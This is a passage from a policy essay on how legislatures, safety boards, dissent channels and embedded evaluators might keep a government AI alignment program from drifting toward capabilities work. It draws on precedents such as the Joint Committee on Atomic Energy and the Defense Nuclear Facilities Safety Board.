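Officials can also refuse to cooperate. Federal News Network's *Trump administration faces bipartisan pushback as lawmakers vet a slew of nominees* (2026) quotes Democratic Senator Gary Peters as saying that the White House budget office was refusing to cooperate with at least 14 GAO audits, at least ten of them required by law. The nominee for the office's second-highest post replied that GAO has seven times as many employees as the budget office and had 50 inquiries open there in mid-2025. The workload complaint is fair, but Republican Senator Joni Ernst also said the office had been very slow to respond. An alignment program with secrets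 to protect would have a better excuse for delay than a budget office has.

Staff would probably notice drift toward capabilities work before any auditor did. Several agencies have channels for dissent, some of which only pass complaints on, while others must resolve them. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the second kind and recommends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement and the employee can appeal. Employees can stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent them. Joseph Rotblat, who agreed to hide his reasons for leaving the Manhattan Project, might have used a surrogate.

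These panels suit questions with a technical answer, such as whether a reactor part will fail. An insider's claim that the program is working on the wrong thing is harder to settle, unless the charter lists permitted activities specifically enough for a panel to apply it.

The law may not protect such a complaint either. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the government's Office of Special Counsel considers it untested whether whistleblower laws cover dissent channels. Contractors are protected when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but an engineer who reported that the alignment teams had lost half their processors would struggle to show a specific danger. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help somewhat, but a law that also protected reports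 of departures from the alignment program's charter would be better.

### Limits on automated research

Automating the research could make a shift from alignment to capabilities much harder for overseers to see. With human researchers, a director has to reassign or hire people, which leaves records. Automated researchers can do either kind of work, so a director could redirect thousands of them in an afternoon without hiring or reassigning staff.

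Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to approve a plan that sets how much authority AI systems may have and lists the safety research they will do. An auditor could compare the systems' actual tasks with that list. She also wants a hard limit on how much AI can speed up the project, because human review has to keep pace. She estimates that at 30 times the normal speed, review could take at least 30 times as many hours. A program that needed 20 reviewers before would then need 600.

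Her limit makes more sense for the single project she imagines than for an alignment program running alongside private companies. If the program limited itself to five times the normal speed while companies worked at 30 times, its alignment research would fall behind the systems it was supposed to make safe. A better rule might limit only agents that train stronger models, leaving those that test existing ones freer to work. Officials would still have to tell the two kinds of work apart, and some research, such as the search for better training methods, belongs to both.

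### What supporters of a race would accept

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) describe what oversight might look like under a sponsor that wants to win the race to superintelligence. The brothers, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how to run and protect a national superintelligence project. They think such a project would have to keep a substantial lead over China and disrupt Chinese efforts.

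They still want a good deal of oversight. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would all have to sign off on risky training runs. A full-time ombudsman with deep technical expertise would assess the danger of losing control and have some authority over the whole project. They also recommend devoting a lot of computing power and staff to research on control, and having some way to halt development if control looks too difficult.

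Nearly all of these people would work for the project, though. The ombudsman would report directly to its leaders, which would help if they didn't know about a danger, but not if they knew and had already decided to favor capabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be harder to ignore because its authority would come from Congress.

Harris and Harris are stronger on how overseers get information. They report that some AI companies use their policy teams to filter what officials learn, and that dozens of people on both sides have complained about this. They want overseers to talk to technical researchers "directly and constantly". Hastings-Woodhouse would also give her board access to staff, but much of the information she describes would come through formal reports. A director could complete a report truthfully without saying that the deception team has no processors this month, which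 a researcher on that team would probably mention in conversation.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1946, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The committee had most of the powers that critics of an alignment program could ask for in an overseer. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes it as one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress.

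The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". The committee had about 20 staff at a time when most committees were limited to four professionals and six clerks. It controlled nearly all legislation on nuclear matters, and from 1951 it had 30 days to block certain decisions before they took effect. In the same year, according to Power Magazine, the Senate let three of its members join the appropriations committee when it dealt with atomic matters. The president couldn't dismiss anyone on the Joint Committee.

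The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exceptional access to information about nuclear weapons. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he learned how many nuclear weapons the country had only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. Before that, the military had refused to tell a subcommittee of his where American nuclear weapons were overseas.

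The Joint Committee mostly used its powers to ask for more nuclear technology. After a few passive years, it began to push a cautious AEC to expand its programs. One scholar credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. It defended the AEC against other members of Congress who wanted to cut spending, and from 1957 it started projects that the president opposed. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied it in 1961, thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission". In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it in 1977, three years after splitting up the AEC.

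The Joint Committee's structure encouraged this enthusiasm for nuclear power. Members could stay as long as they liked and didn't have to give up a seat on another committee, so people who cared about nuclear power tended to join and remain. They shared little of what they learned with other members of Congress, so those members had trouble questioning their judgment. The committee and the executive branch settled many policies in private negotiations. The AEC still tried to hide the discouraging tests of emergency cooling systems from the committee, even though the committee had a legal right to information.

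A committee for an alignment program could also end up promoting AI development if its members came from states that wanted data centers. Limited terms would help, as would giving a second body the same clearances, so that no single group controlled the information. But the Joint Committee isn't a clear case of failed oversight, because developing nuclear technology was part of the AEC's job. Members as committed to alignment as the Joint Committee was to nuclear technology might defend alignment research just as stubbornly.

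A new committee would also have less direct power, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel executive decisions by a vote that never goes to the president. Congress could still fund the program one year at a time and refuse to pay for a training run it disliked.

### A nuclear safety board without power

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the plants and laboratories that make and maintain American nuclear weapons. Congress created it in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the Energy Department protected workers and the public. The department runs these sites and regulates their safety. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the board's appointment process as a model. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. She doesn't recommend the board's powers, since the energy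 secretary must respond to its recommendations but can reject them.

*Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) describes the board's work from the Energy Department's side. The board has resident inspectors at five sites who watch hazardous work, and it receives more than 3,000 documents from the department in a typical year. It also investigates concerns from workers and the public. In 2021 the energy secretary accepted the board's recommendation on nuclear safety requirements. In April 2026 the department still listed a 2019 recommendation, on tritium facilities in South Carolina, among its continuing priorities.

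This shows that the Safety Board has been active, but it is weak evidence of how much the Board has improved safety. Accidents that inspectors prevent leave no record, and nobody can compare these sites with identical ones that had no inspectors. The Board's work is stronger evidence that outsiders can watch secret and dangerous work at close range for decades.

In May 2018 the Energy Department restricted that access with Order 140.1. The order put some facilities off-limits to the Safety Board's inspectors and barred department staff from speaking to the inspectors until headquarters had told the staff what to say, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020). The Safety Board, which had both Republican and Democratic members, objected unanimously, writing that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish the authority granted by Congress", as quoted in Energy Communities Alliance's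 *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings and collaboration* (2018).

GAO auditors later agreed that the order restricted information in ways the law did not. The order also conflicted with a long-standing practice of letting Safety Board staff attend certain meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. In December 2019 Congress amended the law to confirm the Safety Board's access. The department revised its order, but Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020) reports that concerns about access remained.

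So Congress defended its overseer, but it took 19 months. At the fourfold annual growth assumed earlier, the effective size of the largest AI training run would increase about ninefold in that time.

### Empty seats

The law that restored the Safety Board's access also weakened the Board. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the law stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended. Their seats then sat empty until replacements arrived. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), the Board hadn't had all five members since before the pandemic, and a retirement in January 2025 left it with two, one short of a quorum.

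One of those two left that October. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that this left Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member. After a year without a quorum, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board would lose the ability to issue formal recommendations, according to The Spokesman-Review. That year ended in January 2026, and the Safety Board's *Press Releases* page still showed no new member in April.

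The staff have continued to work, and their reviews include the plutonium facility at Los Alamos (Shetty 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). Before the chairman left, he gave senior officials some limited powers, including the power to require reports from the Energy Department (Exchange Monitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*).

Access has become a problem again. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, covers oversight of Nevada's nuclear site. The chair of a safety board, apparently this one, told Congress in summer 2026 that the board couldn't get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. An overseer of an alignment program would need similar records.

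An administration that wants to weaken an advisory board can leave its seats empty, because the work continues without the board's advice. If the law required four of five members to approve every large training run, a board with one member couldn't approve anything and the runs would stop. The administration would then have a strong reason to fill the seats.

The government might fill oversight boards with people who approve everything. After the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, the president could probably also dismiss members of a board with binding powers. Such a board would be safest when different parties controlled the White House and the Senate, because the Senate could refuse to confirm replacements who were too compliant.

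### Evaluators inside AI companies

Private companies have promised a version of the resident inspector. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. By early December, no findings from evaluators working under these pledges had become public, and neither company had given detailed terms. It is therefore too early to say whether the evaluators will see unreleased models or whether they can publish criticism the company dislikes.

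Hastings-Woodhouse notes that both companies had already commissioned the nonprofit METR to evaluate their frontier models, which she compares to an external audit. But a company that commissions an evaluation can decide what to show and when to stop. The new pledges are also voluntary, so they have the same weakness as OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team.

The pledges could still be useful to a government. If evaluators can work inside competing companies without leaking secrets, a public alignment program would find it harder to argue that it can't admit evaluators. The program could also hire people who had already evaluated those companies from the inside.

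### Secrecy and urgency

Harris and Harris themselves state the best objection to relying on oversight. They write that checks and balances slow progress, and that a project must limit information about its major decisions to a small group to prevent leaks. Both pressures would be greatest when a rival seemed close, which is also when a sponsor would be most tempted to turn an alignment program toward capabilities. Officials would then clear fewer overseers and give them less time. The overseers would hear the same alarming intelligence as the sponsor and might come to agree with the sponsor. If they objected, they couldn't explain why in public.

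Defenders of oversight can reply that secrecy doesn't make it impossible, because overseers with security clearances have worked in military settings before. The Joint Committee handled nuclear secrets for three decades, and the Safety Board's inspectors have worked inside weapons plants. Congress's two intelligence committees have had the same right to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and officials can remove secrets from the public version.

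Secrecy can still make oversight poor. The intelligence committees had a right to information when the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". These examples are better evidence about secrecy than about urgency. The Safety Board mostly reviews buildings and procedures that change slowly, while an alignment program might have to make its most important decision in a week.

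Hastings-Woodhouse proposes to deal with urgency by making work much faster to stop than to start. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and work could resume only after the board had seen a safety case. Fast warnings inside a secret system have some precedent. A government network for urgent intelligence called CRITIC cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour in its first year.

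Board approval would slow large training runs. If the board took a week at each of four checkpoints, a three-month run would take nearly a third longer. An alignment program could accept this delay more easily than a project in a close race for AGI, because most of its experiments would use existing models and wouldn't need the board's approval. If the program's director complained that a month's delay to a large training run would let a rival get ahead, the overseers would have good reason to ask whether the program had already changed its purpose.
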